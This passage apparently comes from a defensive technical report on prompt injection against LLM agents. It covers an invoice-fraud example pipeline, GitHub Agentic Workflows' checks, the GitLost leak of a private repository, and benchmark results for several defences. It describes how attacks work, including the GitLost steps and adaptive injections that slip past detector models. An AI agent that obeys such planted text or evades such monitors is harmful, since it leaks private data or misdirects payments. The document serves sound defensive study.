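The sender's address comes from the mail server's authentication check, not from text that the model reads. That address determines the supplier, so an email from one supplier can't trigger a payment to another. The extractor still reports any account number in the email, but the program uses it only for comparison and always takes the payment account from the supplier file.

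Norvik's genuine invoice passes, and the money goes to account 4417. A stranger who uses Norvik's name fails the sender rule. Both of the attacker's original records, the change of stored account and the payment to 9026, go to a clerk before either is carried out. Leaving the account out of the record would also protect the money, but the clerk would get no warning.

Only the clerk can accept a new account. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise keeping human confirmation for financial transfers, even with all their certificates in place. The way the clerk confirms the change matters as well:

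1. The clerk calls the phone number already in the supplier file, whatever number the email gives.
2. The clerk asks Norvik to state its new account number. Reading out 9026 and asking whether it is correct would invite a careless yes.
3. The clerk enters the number that Norvik gave on the phone. The pipeline never copies it from the email.
4. The program releases the held payment to the account now on file.

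The new account then comes from a conversation with Norvik instead of the inbox, and SPA could treat a value as trustworthy after this sort of explicit check. A genuine change of bank will delay a payment until the clerk reaches Norvik, but suppliers rarely change banks, so the clerk should have few of these calls to make.

The rules also need maintenance. A supplier that writes from an unregistered address will fail the sender rule until a clerk adds the address, and a company with many new suppliers will have to confirm many accounts. Fully automating "Handle the requests in this inbox" isn't possible under these rules, because the last row of the delegation table sends every unforeseen request to a person, who has to decide what the company's prompt left open.

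### When the supplier's mailbox is compromised

If an attacker has taken over Norvik's real mailbox, the sender rule passes every email the attacker sends from it. The address is genuine, the mail server's authentication check succeeds, and the attacker can copy the style and layout of Norvik's earlier invoices. The lookup still stops a payment to 9026, because the mailbox doesn't give the attacker access to the company's supplier file.

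Requests remain difficult to check when Norvik is entitled to make them and there is no independent record to compare them with. Suppose an email says that Norvik has delivered half an order and asks the company to pay half now. The real supplier and the intruder could send the same words from the same address, so no classifier, judge or provenance label can tell the two emails apart. A delivery record from the warehouse could settle the matter, but it can't be decided from the email alone.

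*Agent-Sentry* acknowledges a similar limitation for attacks that match both the usual pattern of actions and the user's apparent intent. It suggests adding information from outside the conversation, such as roles, permissions and spending limits. These restrict what an attacker can obtain, but don't establish who wrote a particular email.

Replies can also leak information. If the company lets suppliers request a statement of their unpaid invoices, the pipeline will send one to Norvik's registered address, where the intruder can read it, even though every argument has the right source and the recipient is on file. The company could require a phone call before sending anything sensitive, but that would mean treating each supplier's normal address as unsafe.

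The phone call works because an intruder who controls the mailbox probably doesn't control the phone as well. But if the fraudster is the Norvik employee who answers the phone, the clerk will hear 9026 confirmed and enter it in the supplier file. Zhang and colleagues describe the same limit for their certificates, whose combined protection fails if an attacker controls every source that the certifying programs consult.

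## How GitHub checks agent output before changing a repository

GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, runs several of these checks in sequence in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which has been in preview since February 2026. A team describes a chore in plain language, and an AI agent does it in response to events in a repository, the store that holds a project's files. One common chore is answering issues, which are posts that report faults or ask questions. Almost anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so the agent has to read untrusted text.

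The parts correspond to those of the Norvik pipeline. The team's workflow file contains the trusted prompt, and the agent is the extractor. The agent has read-only permissions, so it can't post a reply itself. Instead it emits a structured request, which GitHub calls a safe output:

```json
{
  "type": "add_comment",
  "item_number": 41,
  "body": "Thanks. This looks like the fault in issue 38."
}
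```

This is a task record with one free-text field, `body`. A separate job with write permission acts as the executor.

### From request to write

GitHub's *Security Architecture*, in a version from May 2026, describes what happens between the agent's request and the change to the repository. With the limits from GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the sequence is:

1. The workflow file lists the types of output the agent may request. Each type has a limit per run, by default one comment, one new issue or ten review comments on code.
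2. Software redacts secrets, such as authentication tokens, from the agent's output.
3. The threat detection job, which uses a model, approves or blocks the output.
4. Software sanitises the text, for example by neutralising dangerous HTML and removing web addresses outside a list of trusted domains.
5. A write job carries out the request. It holds only the permission for that type of output, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

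| Step | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Output types and limits | Permission, plus some format rules such as the length of an issue |
| Redaction | Format: whether the text contains a credential |
| Threat detection | Intent, in part |
| Sanitising | Format |
| Write job | Permission |

Four of the five steps would treat a helpful comment and a harmful one the same way if both were well formed and contained no credentials. Human approval isn't a standard step. Depending on the configuration, GitHub may publish a comment or merge a code change automatically.

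Other protections act before the agent writes anything. Software removes control characters from the issue's text and cuts the text off at half a megabyte, and a firewall restricts which internet domains the agent can contact. Neither affects a plain-English instruction that the agent can follow without contacting anything outside GitHub.

### What the detection job receives and returns

The threat detection job is a judge model that runs once, after the agent has finished. It has no write permission and no access to the agent's running state or the live repository. It works from three files:

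| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `agent_output.json` | The requests the agent made |
| `aw.patch` | The code changes it proposes |
| `prompt.txt` | The workflow's own prompt, as context |

The third file helps the model distinguish intended actions from suspicious ones. For example, a change to a login page is normal in a workflow that fixes bugs but suspicious in one that only labels issues. By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a prompt focused on security. Wording that misleads the agent may well mislead a detector that uses the same engine, but a team can choose a different one.

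The model returns a small record:

```json
{
  "prompt_injection": false,
  "secret_leak": false,
  "malicious_patch": false,
  "reasons": []
}
```

If any of the first three values is true, the workflow fails and GitHub carries out none of the run's requests, even the harmless ones. The same happens if the detection job breaks down, for instance because of a network fault, so an attacker can't bypass the check by crashing it. But an attacker whose issue is blocked can open another one with different wording.

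GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about what the model should look for. The April 2026 version of *Threat Detection* lists prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes, the same categories as the record above. The May version of *Security Architecture* lists leaked secrets, malicious changes and policy violations, such as unauthorised operations, but doesn't mention prompt injection.

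An injection that works often ends in an unauthorised operation, so the two lists overlap, but the model needs different evidence for each. To find an injection, it has to work out why the agent made a request, while a policy violation can be visible in the request itself. None of the three files is a log of what the agent read and where, so the reason for a request is harder to work out.

*Threat Detection* also defines "secret leak" narrowly, as exposed keys, tokens, passwords and credentials. An ordinary document from a private repository contains none of these, even if the company would never publish it.

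Teams can add instructions to the detector's prompt or run their own programs after it, such as a scanner for credentials. They can also switch the job off. One of the examples in *Threat Detection* shows how easily an added check can fail without anyone noticing. It sends the agent's output to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and tests the answer with a line that amounts to this:

```javascript
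const isSafe = answer.toLowerCase().includes("safe");
```

Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe". Because "unsafe" contains "safe", the example approves both. GitHub's own detector would still have run first, but a team that copied the example would have an extra check that never blocks unsafe output.

*Threat Detection* gives no error rates for the job. It offers advice on false positives, such as adding exclusions to the prompt, so GitHub evidently expects some.

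### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma, which had also found ForcedLeak, disclosed an attack on one of these workflows. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow that replied to an issue whenever someone assigned it to a person. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The attack ran as follows:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting.
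2. Along with routine items, the issue asked what the README (a project's introductory file) said in a private repository.
3. The assignment of the issue started the workflow, and the agent fetched the file.
4. The agent requested a comment that answered the questions, and the write job posted it where anyone could read it.

Levi says that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. But *GitLost*, an account on the agent-tools site MCP Directory, reports that the researchers assigned the issue themselves in the demonstration. Waiting would work only where an employee or some automation assigns new issues, although Levi reports that other triggers also worked. The researchers owned all the repositories, and the private file held little more than a heading. The test proves that the route exists but doesn't show that anyone has lost data through it.

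The comment is an altered argument, as in the Norvik example. The workflow posted one comment on that issue, as intended, and the attacker influenced only the comment's content.

MCP Directory quotes the workflow's configuration files, which show most of the checks that applied:

| Check | In the test workflow | Why the comment got through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions | Read-only | The attack only needed the agent to read |
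| Readable repositories | A guard was present, but the quoted file doesn't give its settings | The guard didn't block the private file |
| Output types | Comments only, one per run | The agent requested one comment |
| Redaction and sanitising | Standard steps | The text had no credential or dangerous markup |
| Threat detection | On by default, and the file didn't switch it off | The job must have approved the comment, if it ran |

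The published accounts disagree about which defence failed to recognise the attack. Levi writes that GitHub's "guardrails" failed after the researchers added the word "Additionally", which led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing. MCP Directory takes this to mean that the word got the request past the threat detection job. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead reports that the model refused the request on its own but accepted it as the continuation of an existing task.

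The second reading fits Levi's description better, because the agent's own model does the refusing, while the detection job returns a verdict on finished output. But Expert Insights isn't reliable on every detail. It names GitHub Copilot as the agent, while the configuration quoted by MCP Directory names Claude Opus 4.6. On either reading, the detection job didn't stop the comment.

### What could have stopped the comment

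Threat detection was the only check on the agent's output that could have blocked the comment, because no other check evaluates what the text means. The comment provided some evidence by naming the private repository it quoted, but the detector would also have needed information that this repository was private, which the three files may not include. If the workflow's prompt told the agent to answer questions in issues, the comment also served the stated goal.

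A team could add an instruction to block any comment that quotes another repository. That would probably have caught this comment, but it would be less effective against one that paraphrased the private file without naming its source.

Narrower read access would have been more reliable. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. A workflow that answers public issues has to read untrusted text and post public comments, but it usually doesn't need access to private repositories. If its credential covers only the public repository, the request for the private file returns an error however the attacker words the issue.

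Some workflows do need both kinds of access, for example to check whether a publicly reported fault also affects private code. For these, the missing check is one on where information may go. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes such a check. Like SPA, it labels data for secrecy and integrity, and a small program compares the labels whenever the agent writes:

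```text
the write is allowed if   S(agent) ⊆ S(target)
                    and   I(target) ⊆ I(agent)

S = the set of secrecy labels
I = the set of integrity labels
```

An agent that has read the private repository carries that repository's secrecy label. A public issue has no such label, so the first condition fails. The program then rejects the comment without having to interpret the word "Additionally" or work out what the sales executive wanted. The rule also blocks harmless output, such as a reply that says only "yes, we have fixed this" after the agent has looked at private code.

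The test workflow doesn't seem to have enforced this rule on comments. In the quoted configuration, the safe-outputs tool's setting for what it accepts is a wildcard, `*`. MCP Directory interprets this to mean that a comment can contain anything. If the wildcard refers to secrecy labels, the tool would have accepted text with any label, including private text.

MCP Directory also recommends that a person approve any public output from a workflow that outsiders can trigger. A maintainer who knew the repositories would probably have noticed a private one in the draft reply. This check would delay every reply, and Anthropic's study of approval requests suggests that maintainers would become less attentive as the number of drafts grew.

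SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) lists Noma's recommendations, which include minimal permissions and limits on what an agent can post publicly. Noma also advises builders never to treat user-controlled content as trusted instructions. This advice is no easier to apply here than in the Norvik pipeline because the input is meant to be an instruction, as a Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) pointed out.

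### Who should have prevented it

Several developers replied on the researchers' issue page that GitLost isn't a flaw in GitHub. The workflow file requested only read access to its own repository, according to MCP Directory. The wider access came from a token that the researchers created and gave to the agent, and GitHub tells teams in its documentation to keep such access to a minimum.

MCP Directory accepts the facts but replies that a demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates. It expects some real organisations also use one broad token because that is more convenient than using many narrow ones. This seems likely, but nobody has published a count of how many do, so GitLost is weak evidence of how many workflows are exposed.

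*Security Architecture* supports part of the developers' case. It states that the safe-outputs layer doesn't protect against someone assigning the wrong permissions when creating a credential. It also says that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify a repository, and GitLost didn't disprove this, since the agent modified nothing in the private repository. The design mainly guards against unwanted changes, but the attack used a permitted change to publish information.

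GitHub's response is poorly documented. Noma notified GitHub before publishing and proposed adding a note to the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't yet added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks, which sells security products, states in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure, but gives no source.

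## How far the reported results can be trusted

GitHub's documentation gives no error rates for the threat detection job, so a team has little basis for deciding how much to rely on it. Research papers report error rates, but mostly on benchmarks, and a company can learn about its own pipeline from those rates only if its tasks and the attacks it faces resemble those in the benchmark.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

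PlanGuard's 0% attack success rate was measured on the InjecAgent benchmark. To build the test cases, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 17 user requests and 62 attacker instructions, corrected them by hand, and paired every request with every instruction. Each run starts after the agent has called the tool needed for the user's request. The tool's response contains the attacker's instruction in a field that an outsider could write, such as the text of a doctor's review. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action calls the tool the attacker wants it to use. For data theft, the agent must also send the data to the attacker.

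InjecAgent tests one or two decisions about a piece of text that is conspicuous because the instruction fills the entire text field. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might mix the instruction with ordinary content, as the Norvik attacker does. The main score also covers only attacks, so a check that blocked every action would score perfectly.

Zhan and colleagues found that agents followed planted instructions more often when the field could hold almost any text, such as a tweet, than when it had a narrow purpose, such as the name of a calendar event. They suggest that an instruction blends in better among varied content. This finding is directly relevant to the design of task records.

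*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic test. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace, chooses its own tools, and may need up to 18 tool calls to finish a task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, and later versions have 949 attack cases.

Ordinary code scores each run by checking the agent's answer and the state of the simulation before and after, such as the list of bank transactions. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that this kind of scoring separates attacks that succeed from tool calls the model only hallucinated.

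AgentDojo's attacks are a bigger limitation. Most of the results in earlier sections come from attacks built on a few fixed templates, mainly one that presents the attacker's task as an important message to deal with first. Many of those attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence in which the model picks its tools before reading any outside text, and attack success fell to 7.5%. In 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so an exact tool list would stop the other 83%. This fits the results for plain tool lists in the later tests of Sapien. So a defence can score well on AgentDojo mainly by blocking unauthorised actions.

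### PIArena and AutoDojo

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare many defences under the same conditions and include attacks that change in response to the defence.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 sets of ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions, summarising reports and completing code. A model writes a planted task to suit each text. The task is meant to make the answer include a phishing link, promote a product, falsely deny the user access, or imitate a system failure. In the adaptive version, another model rewrites the planted text in ten styles. If those fail, it makes the text less noticeable if the defence caught it, or more forceful if the target model ignored it.

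Geng and colleagues used a judge model to decide whether each attack succeeded. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found 98% correct. They ran the main comparison of eight defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With no defence, the plain planted task succeeded 56% of the time and the adaptive version 99%. With PISanitizer, which cleans the text before the model reads it, the plain version succeeded 11% of the time and the adaptive version 86%. Only one defence, a detector called Attention Tracker, kept the adaptive attack's success rate near zero, but it cut average utility from 74% to 15%.

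Larger models were vulnerable too. On one set of questions, the plain planted task succeeded against GPT-5 in 70% of cases and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. These rates are far higher than those for recent models on AgentDojo, possibly because adding a link to an answer looks less harmful than making a payment. A model that refuses planted payments may still copy an attacker's text into a record's note.

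*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulated environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces their fixed attack text with planted text that a model writes and revises over six rounds. The model receives only a count of the text's successes across several user requests, with no information about which defence is running. This is fairly realistic for payment fraud, since an attacker can count the payments that arrive.

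The table shows results for seven of the ten defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on three of AgentDojo's four settings. PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that delete suspicious sentences. DRIFT plans the agent's steps and has a model check them. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value comes from untrusted text.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
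|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues didn't let the search fall back on an existing attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the safer estimate. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also built ROPE, so ROPE's result needs confirmation from another team.

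A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would appear highly effective.

One of AutoDojo's cases closely resembles the Norvik email. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker has written text into the bill's file. PIGuard deletes most of the fixed attack because the text reads like a message to an AI assistant. The adaptive attack looks like an ordinary bill, with an amount due and a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard leaves this text unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker.

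PIArena includes a test of the same problem without payments. The attacker plants a false answer to the user's question, rather than an instruction. With no defence, the model repeated the false answer in 81% of cases. The rate was the same with PIGuard and 78% with DataFilter. Geng and colleagues conclude that neither models nor defences can verify whether the information is correct, which is also the difficulty with account 9026.

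### What the four benchmarks leave out

| Benchmark | Altered arguments | Tasks that require acting on instructions in the text | Task records |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | None | None | Tool calls |
| AgentDojo | Possible, but not scored separately | 4 of the 57 tasks that AutoDojo uses | Tool calls |
| PIArena | None, but one test with false facts | None | None |
| AutoDojo | Included, but not scored separately | 16 of 117 | Tool calls |

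Ma and colleagues produced AutoDojo's task counts by classifying every request by how much it leaves for outside text to specify. "Do all the tasks on my TODO list" leaves the action open, while "Pay this bill" names the action but leaves the amount and recipient open. The company's original prompt is mostly of the second type, and "Handle the requests in this inbox" is of the first.

The fixed attack against an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, 63.9% where it left only values open, and 43.3% where it specified everything. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 54.2% of open-action cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. The 54.2% is 13 of 24 cases, all based on four tasks, so it could easily be quite different on a larger set. The same pattern appeared in AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping settings but not in its everyday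 tasks. An average over a whole benchmark probably understates the risk for a pipeline whose purpose is to act on emails.

No benchmark in the table tests an extractor that turns an email into a task record while an attacker tries to change the record. Three of the four test an agent's tool calls, and those failure rates don't carry over exactly to an extractor. PIArena has an information extraction category, but its answers are plain text. LLMStructBench covers extraction from email into JSON but was designed to measure accuracy. The parameter-poisoning cases of Wang, Ma and colleagues are the closest match, but they also test tool calls.

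A company can build its own small test from past emails. For each email, it would need the genuine version, an altered version, the correct record for each version, and the supplier file as it stood on the day of the email.

### Guarantees that don't depend on a model

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers reported near-zero success rates for the majority. Ma and colleagues point out that all 12 defences relied on prompting, training or filtering, and that none restricted what an agent could do.

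An attacker who can try many wordings will look for one that a model misjudges, but rewording doesn't affect a program that compares 4417 with 9026. Most checks combine both kinds of decision, so it helps to separate what code enforces from what a model or a person has to judge correctly.

| Check | Enforced by code | Left to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Only listed actions and well-formed values pass | Whether the values are right |
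| Restricted fields | No field can hold an instruction | Which permitted value the extractor picks |
| Reference plan | Tools outside the plan don't run | Whether the plan matches what the user wants |
| Source labels and policies | A value from an email can't enter a reserved argument | Whether someone reserved that argument |
| Supplier lookup | Money goes only to the account on file | Whether the file is correct |
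| Detector or judge model | Nothing about intent | The whole verdict |

Gong and Deng call PlanGuard a "deterministic firewall" against planted instructions. This is accurate for tools outside the plan, as long as the plan itself is sound. Their claim that no action can deviate from the user's intent is too strong, because a model decides whether to accept altered arguments.

AutoDojo's results support the distinction. Its adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which uses a model to check at runtime whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the banking or Slack settings with any of the five models tested there. Up to 5% succeeded in the travel setting, so even CaMeL's guarantee covers only what its policies specify.

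### A hypothetical day of 10,000 records

Suppose a company processes 10,000 task records a day, 10 of them malicious. A check catches 95% of the malicious records and wrongly blocks 1.49% of the rest. The 1.49% is PlanGuard's overall false positive rate on InjecAgent, and the other figures are invented.

```text
malicious records caught:    10 × 0.95        =   9.5
legitimate records blocked:  9,990 × 0.0149   ≈ 149

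share of alarms that are real:  9.5 / (9.5 + 149) ≈ 6%
```

Because attacks are so rare, about 94% of the check's alarms are false, even though both of its error rates are low. On a benchmark with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate records, about 98% of the same check's alarms would be correct.

If a clerk spends three minutes on each alarm, the day's roughly 158 alarms take about eight hours. One in every 17 alarms is a real attack, and the clerk may start to approve records too readily, as the testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests did. If the clerk approved half of the real attacks, the check and the clerk together would stop fewer than five of the ten attacks.

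Catching more attacks would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real, which would reach only 6.3% even if the check caught all ten. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would then be real.

A lookup in the supplier file could well achieve this for payments, because suppliers rarely change banks. The lookup also gives the clerk both account numbers to compare, but an alarm from a detector or judge may come with no evidence except the email, which the attacker wrote.

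The company would also have to measure its own false positive rate. PlanGuard's rate was 27% on part of InjecAgent when it ran without its model check. At that rate, the company would get about 2,700 false alarms a day, too many for a clerk to review.

### What the checks cost

AutoDojo allows a comparison of lost utility under the same conditions. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed with no attack:

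| Defence | What runs in addition | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | A small classifier on each sentence | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| ProtectAI | A small classifier on each sentence | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| DataFilter | A model that rewrites each tool output | 64.9% | 41.7% |
| Progent | A model that writes and updates a policy | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | A model that plans and checks each step | 49.1% | 18.3% |
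| ROPE | Tracking of where sensitive values came from | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| CaMeL | A second model for untrusted text, and policy checks | 26.3% | Not tested |

*AgentDyn* (2026) describes a benchmark built mainly to test whether defences remain usable, and its developers consider its attacks relatively weak against the latest models. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn's tasks include helpful instructions from third parties, like those in supplier emails. Progent reduced utility by only 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo but by 40 on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues note that when a request doesn't specify the action, Progent and DRIFT often permit only read-only tools. This stops the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine invoice.

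Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. A utility score doesn't measure the work of writing them. CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed 52.6% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 77.2% for the undefended agent.

The number of extra model calls depends on when a check runs. PlanGuard makes one call per request to write the plan and another for each action that needs its model check. Progent and DRIFT call their additional model at every step. In a pipeline that processes 10,000 records a day, a judge that reads every record adds 10,000 calls a day, while a stored plan and a supplier lookup add none.

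The reported delays come from each defence's own paper, and the papers used different models and tasks, so the figures can only roughly rank the defences by speed. DataFilter adds less than a second per task and Sapien usually adds a minute or more, but neither delay matters much for an invoice. The 149 legitimate records blocked in the hypothetical example are likely to be a bigger problem for the company than either delay, since each one waits for a clerk.
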